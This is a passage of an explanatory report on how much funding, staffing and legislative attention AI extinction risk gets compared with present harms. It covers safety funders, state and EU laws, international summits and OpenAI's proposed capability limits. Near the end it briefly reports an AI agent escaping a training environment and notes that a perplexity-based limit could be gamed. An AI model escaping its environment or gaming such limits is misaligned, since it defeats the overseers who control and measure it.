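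The companies' interest in safety doesn't always match their reputations. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify by title 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at DeepMind, but falling steadily at Anthropic, which presents itself as the most safety-conscious of the three. Titles give limited information about content, and Anthropic may have started writing more about its products. The trend is a reason not to judge a company by its early publications, but it is weak evidence of how many people there work on safety.

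### How many people

By the most detailed estimate, about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in September 2025. The number of technical researchers rose from about 300 to 600, and the number of people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. The estimate is based on a list of organisations, with the staff count for each one taken from its website or guessed.

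The list leaves out many people, including university researchers who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation, and its coverage of Chinese institutes is thin. Its figures for companies look low, with 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Researchers who read the list said their own groups were larger than listed, or that dozens of organisations were missing.

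The count also includes some people it shouldn't. It includes 25 people from one Cambridge centre, although a member of the centre's staff thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. It includes 15 each from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both work mostly on present harms. Apart Research is listed twice. These errors are much smaller than the omissions, so the true total for 2025 was probably well above 1,100.

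By spring 2026, nobody had made a reliable estimate of the field's size that year. If it had kept growing at about 40% a year, its average rate since 2022, it would have around 1,500 people. It may have grown faster, because short research fellowships, the usual way into the field, expected to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, more than the whole workforce on the 2025 list. But many fellows are students or recent graduates, some will go into other work, and organisations say they lack experienced researchers to supervise them.

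The 2025 list includes 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and ten at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Alexander Berger, who runs the largest private funder of AI safety, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that government institutes like these have had trouble keeping staff.

### How much money

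Philanthropic funding has grown even faster than staff. Berger's organisation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

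Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders, with totals for 2025 and forecasts for 2026. Manifund gives grants itself, and many of the figures are estimates.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
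| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | about 32 | 138 |
| Total | about 570 | about 1,850 |

Some of this money is counted twice, because funders give to each other. Several of the forecasts are also weakly supported. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants by November, and the $200 million for Longview comes from a recruitment page that the organisation has since taken down. Without those two forecasts, the total for 2026 would be $1.4 billion, still well over twice the figure for 2025.

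Not all of this money is for preventing extinction. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes AI's effects on young people, and Macroscopic's $100 million also has to cover animal welfare. By contrast, Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving's new programme for people starting AI safety organisations automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so it would probably turn away a plan to audit hiring software for bias.

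Government spending is smaller and harder to add up. Britain announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for an American institute in 2024. The British institute also runs a fund of over £27 million for alignment research, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities. In the United States, two federal science agencies offer university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI.

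The largest gap in the figures is companies' spending on their own safety research. We know more about what they give to others. Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years. The leading AI companies' joint AI Safety Fund, which began in 2023 with just over $10 million, now seems to be winding down. In-house spending is surely much larger, since a single team of well-paid researchers with plenty of computing power could spend $10 million in a few months.

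The philanthropic total of $1.85 billion is less than 2% of the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July. It is about 0.3% of the roughly $650 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned, early in 2026, to invest during the year, much of it in data centres for AI.

A bigger industry doesn't necessarily need proportionally more safety research, so the industry's size isn't the right standard. Jones's model is more useful because it starts from the size of the risk. For a 1% risk of extinction, optimal spending in the model is more than 1% of US GDP, and 1% alone is about 170 times the philanthropic total. Even if companies and governments spent ten times as much on safety as philanthropists do, the combined spending would be far below that. For a much smaller risk, though, optimal spending in the model is zero.

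More money may also achieve less than it used to, as the idea of neglectedness implies. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is the main limit on its work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which advertises jobs at Coefficient Giving, suggests that one new grantmaker could direct over $30 million in the first year, and that without such people the money often sits unused. A recruiter has reason to make a job sound important, but a funder that can't find enough staff to give its money away is limited by more than a lack of money.

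### Is there less money for present harms?

A proper answer would need a similar list of funders for work on present harms, which would be difficult to make because very little of that spending is labelled AI ethics. Universities pay many of the people who study bias, banks pay to detect fraud, and companies pay lawyers and engineers to comply with privacy and discrimination laws.

Within philanthropy, safety probably does get more money than other AI issues. In 2025, MacArthur, Ford, Mozilla and other American foundations promised $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, one of the largest programmes outside safety, which covers AI's effects on jobs, education, democracy and the arts, among other subjects. That is about $100 million a year, and the safety funders expect to give about 18 times as much in 2026. It would take a lot of smaller grants to close that gap.

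The funding gap doesn't show that AI safety took money from work on present harms. Coefficient Giving's money comes from people who set out to fund neglected problems, and its other main interests are global health and farm animal welfare. If it stopped funding AI safety, malaria charities would be stronger candidates for the money than researchers who study biased software.

Coefficient Giving's other causes don't seem to be losing money to AI safety. It directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, of which roughly $650 million went to causes other than AI safety. Smith reports that it is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. If half of that goes to AI safety, the other causes will get about $1 billion, about 50% more than in 2025. AI safety is more likely to crowd out other work where a budget is fixed, as when a university department has only one post to fill.

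### Who pays

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the money on Manifund's list for 2025 and 54% of the forecast for 2026. Most of what it has given away so far came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, more than double the previous amount.

Funding for the field is more concentrated than the list suggests, because the same donors finance several funds. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that 86% of its 2025 grants went to AI. In 2026 Tallinn provided $34 million of SFF's main round and Moskovitz provided $29 million, and both are backing a new fund called Lightcone Commons.

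People inside and outside the field worry that its funding is too concentrated. Between 30 and 60 people decide on most AI safety grants worldwide. Coefficient Giving won't fund some types of project, and a researcher it turns down has few other places to apply. If its staff have misjudged which dangers matter most, much of the field will share the mistake.

Critics on the American right see something more like a coordinated campaign. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, objected that allies of Anthropic finance organisations that warn about AI. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Critics of that attack called it a distraction from growing public concern, a charge people usually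 make against talk of extinction.

The donors helped to create the field, but they don't control most of its research. Of the 954 safety papers at the three big conferences in 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with five out of nine in 2019. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of just 120 papers over the whole period. This count will have missed some links, but most of the recent growth seems to come from ordinary AI researchers who have become interested in safety. The donors' influence is probably greater in policy and advocacy, where fewer people have a university salary to rely on.

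The objection about Anthropic may become more serious. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, though Berger denied that it was "the Anthropic Foundation". Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public, which would make many of their staff rich enough to become large donors. Berger's rough figure for the giving that the two listings might produce was $40 billion a year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked this figure to Coefficient Giving's future, although it covers giving to every cause and through every foundation.

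Even a small part of it would transform AI safety, but would also create a conflict of interest. Organisations that call for a halt to AI development would depend on donors whose fortunes would shrink if development stopped. Some funders have taken precautions. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving donates its stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity so that it won't profit from the policies it supports. Neither measure would stop a grantee from softening its criticism to please a future donor.

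### Money in politics

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation now spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Three weeks before the midterms, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported about $50 million in election spending by supporters of AI safety regulation. The totals cover different periods, so they don't give an exact ratio of the two sides' spending.

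The donors don't divide neatly into industry and its critics. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation, while OpenAI's president was funding the other side. A critic could see Anthropic's donation as proof that safety rules suit a large company, but the split is equally good evidence that AI companies disagree about regulation.

Lobbying adds to the industry's advantage. Meta disclosed about $24 million in federal lobbying in 2024, on AI and many other subjects, while OpenAI disclosed less than $2 million. The safety field's much larger research budget can't easily make up the difference, because American charities may not campaign for candidates and may do only limited lobbying. For example, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for alignment research, can't be spent on television advertisements in a Senate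 race.

### One researcher in five, or one in 170

Estimating AI safety's share of the field requires a total for AI researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues sent their survey to 99,516 authors of AI papers, so 100,000 is a reasonable round number. The narrowest count of safety researchers is the 600 technical staff at safety organisations in 2025. The broader counts use Roytburg and Miller's data on authors from 2020 to 2025.

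| Who counts | Number | Share of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time technical staff at safety organisations | 600 | 0.6% |
| Authors of two or more papers, all on safety only | 1,233 | 1.2% |
| Authors of two or more papers on safety, ethics or both | 4,564 | 4.6% |
| Authors of at least one paper on safety, ethics or both | 20,690 | 20.7% |

The broadest definition gives a share more than 30 times as large as the narrowest. Much of the difference is between people who work on the subject every day and people who once put their name to a paper about it. Suppose the 4,564 repeat authors spend a fifth of their time on safety or ethics. That is the equivalent of about 900 full-time researchers:

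4,564 × 0.2 ≈ 900, or 0.9% of 100,000

The total of 100,000 is uncertain because the survey's mailing list didn't include every AI researcher. A larger total would make all the shares smaller.

The lower figures are the relevant ones for judging whether extinction risk is neglected, because the higher ones include everybody who has written about biased software. The 600 is certainly too low, because the list missed many company and university researchers. But even if the true number is three times as high, fewer than 2% of AI researchers work full-time on technical safety, and many of them study problems that would need solving even if AI posed no threat to human survival.

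## Laws, hearings and summits

Politicians can give a risk attention by talking about it, passing laws on it or enforcing those laws. Critics say that talk of extinction leads politicians to write rules for future AI instead of the AI in use today. People who worry about extinction say that years of public concern have produced hardly any law. In the United States, counts of bills weaken the critics' claim, because most new AI laws deal with present harms. The few laws on catastrophic risk mainly require companies to publish their plans.

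### What American states have passed

Congress has left most AI regulation to the states. State legislators introduced almost 700 AI bills in 2024, according to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), and over 1,000 in 2025, according to the Free State Foundation (2026). Most bills fail, and Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 159 AI laws enacted in 2025 and 109 in the first half of 2026.

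Two states, California and New York, passed laws in 2025 on catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI models. If Brennen's total includes both, they made up 1.3% of that year's AI laws. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that a handful of states considered similar bills in 2026 and only Illinois passed one. Connecticut adopted one part of this kind of law, protection for employees who report dangers. By contrast, AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later* found 91 bills on transparency and labelling alone.

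| Subject | What state legislators did |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 188 bills in 38 states by March 2026 |
| Companion chatbots | More than 100 bills and 14 laws by July 2026 |
| Transparency and labelling | 91 bills |
| Health insurers' use of AI | At least six laws in the first half of 2026 |
| Catastrophic risk from advanced models | A handful of bills in 2026, one of which passed |

These counts depend on dates and definitions. The Free State Foundation found 22 chatbot bills in March, whereas Brennen found over 100 by July. The total of 276 enacted bills in the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or consensus* includes state budgets that pay for AI research. But catastrophic risk would not rank near the top under any reasonable definition.

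Counting laws also gives a short labelling rule the same weight as a law on the world's most powerful models. Only a few companies build such models, and nearly all the American ones do business in California, so one Californian law can cover most of the industry, whereas regulating chatbots nationwide through state law would take 50 laws. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* found growing scrutiny of advanced models. Three laws may therefore represent more legislative effort than the percentage suggests.

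Colorado is the critics' best example. In 2024 it passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as whom to hire. Legislators postponed the law and then, in 2026, cut it back sharply. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, in the same two years that the number of states with laws on catastrophic risk rose from zero to three.

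A shift towards child safety explains this pattern better than crowding out, which would also produce it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", but exempted laws on child safety and data centres. States then turned to those subjects. Only California and New York, both under Democratic control, had passed companion-chatbot laws in 2025. In the first half of 2026, six Democratic-controlled states and eight Republican-controlled ones passed such laws or similar ones. Brennen thinks the order may have contributed to the change, though chatbots and data centres would probably have attracted attention anyway. Child safety seems to have drawn legislators' attention away from bias, and there is little sign that extinction risk did.

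### What the laws require

California's first attempt at a law on catastrophic risk, SB 1047, was the most demanding. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper that disputes a leading argument that AI could take over, describes the bill as aimed largely at existential risk. The bill set a lower threshold of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Before training a very large model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. The developer would also have needed a safety plan and outside audits, and the state could have sued the developer over serious harm.

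Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. Someone worried about biased hiring software could make the same objection. He also argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, which someone worried about engineered pandemics could argue too.

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. It dropped the shutdown and audit requirements and relies on disclosure. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when a model passes a danger threshold. New York's RAISE Act is similar and explicitly includes loss of control. Illinois added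 yearly outside audits.

The EU AI Act covers both kinds of risk. Its duties on systemic risk apply to the most capable general-purpose models. The code of practice that companies can use to comply with them lists loss of control as one of four risks to assess. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems mostly address present harms, such as unfair decisions about jobs, loans and school places.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status and penalties |
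|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million and take more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Full shutdown, safety plan, outside audits | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above the same computing threshold with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; report imminent dangers within 24 hours | In force since January 2026; up to $1 million per violation |
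| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, effective January 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of such models | Similar to California and New York, plus yearly outside audits | Passed in 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Makers of the most capable models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect against theft | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
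| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers and users of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing | Manage risks, check data, keep records, ensure human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US Take It Down Act | People who post intimate images without consent, and platforms that host them | Platforms must remove the images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a request | In force; criminal penalties for posters, federal enforcement against platforms |

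California can fine a company that breaks its own safety framework, but SB 53 gives the state no power to reject a weak framework or forbid the release of a model. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, and it can impose far larger fines. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined $1.5 billion in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how willing it is to use them.

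Laws on present harms tend to be more specific. The Take It Down Act sets a deadline in hours for removing a picture. The chatbot laws that Brennen describes require a warning that the chatbot isn't human and steps to deal with self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Legislators can write such rules because they know what the harm is. Nobody can yet write a rule that precise for keeping a superintelligent system under control, which partly explains why the laws on catastrophic risk have companies write the rules themselves.

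The complaint that the laws help large companies gets some support from Illinois, where OpenAI endorsed a bill after opposing similar ones elsewhere, according to Engine. A large company can afford auditors, and may prefer that every state copy the same law rather than write its own. But the revenue threshold in SB 53 exempts small competitors from its main duties, so that law seems unlikely to shut them out.

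### The European amendment as a test

In 2026, European politicians were under pressure to simplify the EU's AI Act. They amended it through the Digital Omnibus but kept the main duties for models with systemic risk. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, in most cases from August 2026 to December 2027. It also banned AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, with effect from 2 December.

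The rules against biased hiring software have been delayed by 16 months, while the rules that cover loss of control continue. But the ban on nudification apps, which also addresses a present harm, took effect within a year of being proposed. European politicians would probably not have added a new prohibition like this if they had lost interest in present harms.

The Commission said the delay was needed because the technical standards weren't ready and businesses needed relief. Cost to companies fits the pattern better than a preference between present and future harms. Few legitimate companies lose anything from a ban on nudification apps. The systemic-risk duties affect perhaps a couple of dozen developers. The high-risk duties would affect thousands of employers, banks and software firms, which all had a reason to ask for more time. Downs's issue-attention cycle would also predict this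 for a problem whose causes benefit powerful groups.

### Documents that mention a risk

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of American federal AI policy, examined 684 laws, bills, executive orders and other federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model scored each document on each of 24 risks: 1 if the document didn't mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly, and 3 if it set out measures against the risk in some detail.

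Security flaws, unreliable systems and failures of governance received the most attention. Environmental harm and most social and economic risks received less. For almost every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it scored 3. The study also compared the documents with the views of 272 experts on which sectors are most vulnerable to AI. Finance and healthcare got relatively little attention given how vulnerable the experts thought they were, while public administration and national security got a lot.

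These results don't fit either complaint well, because an unreliable system could be a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or a model that doesn't follow its operators' instructions, and security flaws worry people in both camps. The method also has limits. The researchers had compared the language model with human reviewers on only six documents before using it on the rest. An earlier version of the same project, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the model had misapplied "governance failure", one of the risks that seemed to get the most coverage. The study gives a proposal that died in committee the same weight as a law. It also leaves out general laws on fraud and discrimination, which apply to uses of AI too, so it makes present harms look less regulated than they are.

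A forum post, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, graded 21 laws, frameworks and similar instruments on eight areas of risk, which gives 168 combinations. In 58% of them the instrument didn't address the risk, and in another 30% it only mentioned it. Just 2%, or about three combinations, had both substantive rules and enforcement. One person's grades are open to argument, but Hung and colleagues, using a different method, also found that official documents name many more risks than they act on.

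### Speeches and hearings

AI still takes up little of parliaments' time. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments. The share that dealt with AI rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026. They were studying AI and work, and didn't count references to extinction, but their total sets a ceiling. Even if every speech about AI had mentioned extinction, that would have been fewer than one speech in 50. If extinction came up as often as it did in news articles about AI's harms, 7.2%, the figure for 2026 would be

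1.70% × 0.072 ≈ 0.12%

or about one speech in 800. Politicians may of course mention extinction more or less often than journalists do.

Chueri and Törnberg found that 55.2% of politicians' proposals on AI and work were about investing in AI and helping people adopt it, 21.8% were about regulating or restricting it, 20.6% were about training, and 2.3% were about compensating people who lose out. Conservative, liberal and radical-right parties mostly presented AI as an opportunity, even though workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. The radical left supported restrictions most clearly. In these debates, concern about lost jobs competed for attention mainly with enthusiasm about growth.

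Senator Bernie Sanders made the same complaint about jobs in February 2026, when he told the Senate that he knew of nobody in Congress who was "even talking about this issue in a serious way" (Congressional Record, 2026). He was exaggerating, but he would have had little reason to say it if present harms dominated the debate.

Extinction comes up in hearings, usually alongside other concerns. At a 2025 House hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a rogue AI army. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who describes the hearing in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, was pleased that members asked about loss of control but thought they were still obsessed with beating China. In April 2026 a House subcommittee held a discussion that turned "toward the existential", according to *Lawmakers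 gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026). Members also asked about pornographic fakes, civil servants who put sensitive data into chatbots, and military AI that might refuse an order on moral grounds, and nobody seems to have had to drop one worry to raise another.

Campaigners have been trying to get legislators to consider the risk of extinction from AI. By March 2026, the campaign group ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices, or about one in six of the offices of Congress's 535 voting members, according to *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). In Canada and Germany, where it had one member of staff per country, the number of lawmakers briefed rose from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes one official who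 calls superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Campaigners supplied these figures and chose the quotations, and a politician who accepts a briefing may not agree with it. The figures do show that a small organisation can reach many legislators quickly, which would be harder if legislators had already heard the case many times.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

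Governments came closest to treating extinction as the main risk from AI at the international AI summits, but that focus didn't last. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes its purpose as addressing existential risk. The summit's declaration was more cautious. It referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and to problems in keeping AI under control, but it never used the word "existential", and it also listed bias, privacy and fairness. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU supported it.

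| Summit | Official name | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI; start of an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Declaration on safety, innovation and inclusion; voluntary promises from 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign |
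| Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Declaration centred on access to AI, development and economic benefits |

At Seoul the companies promised to say in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. This was the most specific commitment from any of the four meetings, but it had no penalties. SB 53 and the RAISE Act later wrote part of it into law by requiring large developers to publish such plans.

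At the Paris summit, attention moved from catastrophic risk to investment and access. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the meeting that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Britain joined America in declining to sign the summit's statement, but for a different reason, complaining that it included too little about global governance and national security. The summit disappointed people who fear extinction, and it did little about present harms. Its focus on inclusion might have encouraged ethics researchers, but its statement imposed no more duties than Bletchley's had.

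Britain and the United States both announced national AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was told to concentrate on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The international network of institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name.

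Britain's decision looks like a case of crowding out, because a public body with a limited budget announced that it would concentrate on the most serious risks and leave bias to others. But in the same announcement it gained a new team on criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse. The government chose security over fairness, and some of those security problems already exist. Pressure from a new American administration that disliked work on bias may also have mattered more than fear of extinction.

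### Trump, the task force and "guardrails"

The dates of events in late 2026 only weakly support the story that researchers warned of extinction, the public became afraid, and politicians then began to act. Sanders promised legislation the day after Coxon's posts of 8 September, but Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) had reported his plan on 3 September, so the posts can't have prompted the bill.

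Senator Sanders wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Axios called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Representative Greg Casar, who joined him, complained in a statement from Sanders's office that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". The bill is not law, but it shows that at least some politicians now talk about superintelligence in the same terms as Yudkowsky and Soares.

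On 14 September, Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy humanity "a HOAX", as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) reported that he compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change.

Two days earlier Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman had supported him. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever demanded regulation that would bankrupt them. He evidently didn't think the warnings were good for business. Technology shares slipped that morning at the prospect of less building, so investors may have agreed with him, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

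Trump's government had been more cautious than his posts suggested. It had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, according to ABC News, and Brennen wrote in July that it had restricted or delayed the release of several on national security grounds. These are among the few times any government has stopped a company from releasing a model. Officials did so without a new AI law and without saying that AI might destroy humanity.

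Several announcements followed:

- On 29 September Trump and the heads of AI companies signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews of the technology. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) has the president's own description of it in the title.
- On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported would be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It followed a meeting with company leaders the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).
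- In an interview that Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) covered on 9 November, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats, provided that rules did not leave the United States far behind China.

The task force's name suggests more concern about superintelligence than its purpose does. According to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), Trump said it would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and would protect Americans' interests. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that he had also ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Use of the term in federal documents would therefore rise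 suddenly in late 2026 because of the order, not because of fear of superintelligence.

Trump's position stayed much the same, even though his tone varied and the November interview sounded like a change of heart. He thought companies should mostly supervise themselves and the government should step in when it sees a threat to national security. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported on 13 September, the day before the "hoax" posts, that he was not against some guardrails. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". If his tone did soften, the polls, the midterm elections, the summer's hacks and his meeting with the executives are all possible reasons, and there isn't enough evidence in the record to separate their effects from that of the warnings.

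### OpenAI's proposal for limits

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they gave human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up that control. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They proposed that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

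OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Each time the model predicts the next piece of text, it gives some probability to the piece that actually comes next. Perplexity is

1 / (the typical probability given to the correct piece)

where "typical" means the geometric average. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A better model might get down to 4. The measure is simple, and companies already calculate it during training.

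Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, may not be a good measure of danger. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, because that can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text. Kaplan still published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI.

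The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI did report that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, and OpenAI argues that without shared rules the cautious companies will fall behind. Altman told the UN Security Council the same month that countries should adopt common standards, but they haven't yet done so.

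OpenAI could make part of the promise binding without waiting for anybody else. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so if OpenAI wrote a limit into its framework and then broke it, California could fine the company up to $1 million. The law also lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

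## How much attention slow and systemic risks receive

The limits OpenAI proposed in November concern how capable AI models may become. Some researchers worry that even if no model ever escapes or attacks anyone, people could gradually lose their jobs, their influence over governments and finally any way of getting either back. They complain that the debate over "extinction" and "present harms" leaves out dangers like this. Studies of policy documents and company reports partly support this complaint, though AI takeover gets little attention in the same documents.

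### "Near-term" and "long-term"

Before 2023, people often described the dispute as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that these labels merge four separate questions about what a researcher studies:

- **Capabilities:** today's AI systems, or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** effects on society now, or effects far in the future?
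- **Certainty:** problems that people understand fairly well, or speculative ones?
- **Extremity:** effects of every size, or mainly very large ones?

"Near-term" usually suggests current systems with immediate, well-understood effects, while "long-term" suggests advanced systems with distant, uncertain and enormous ones. These features are matters of degree and can combine in many ways, so someone who studies how today's data collection might change people's expectations of privacy over the next 50 years doesn't fit either label.

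Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting such long-term effects of current AI, and also what might happen over the following five to ten years. They didn't count papers to check this. Most of their own work was on these subjects, though they say they chose the subjects because others had neglected them.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also showed how the labels lead people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two sides really disagreed about how important and useful it was to work on the problem now.

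### How smaller harms could add up

Kasirzadeh contrasts the accumulative path, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society, with a "decisive" one, in which a single superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. On the accumulative path, damage from many ordinary systems spreads through the economy, politics and the military, and these harms make each other worse. Climate change is similar in that many tiny emissions add up to a large total.

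Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals have taken over household devices to attack infrastructure. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust the news or their governments can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

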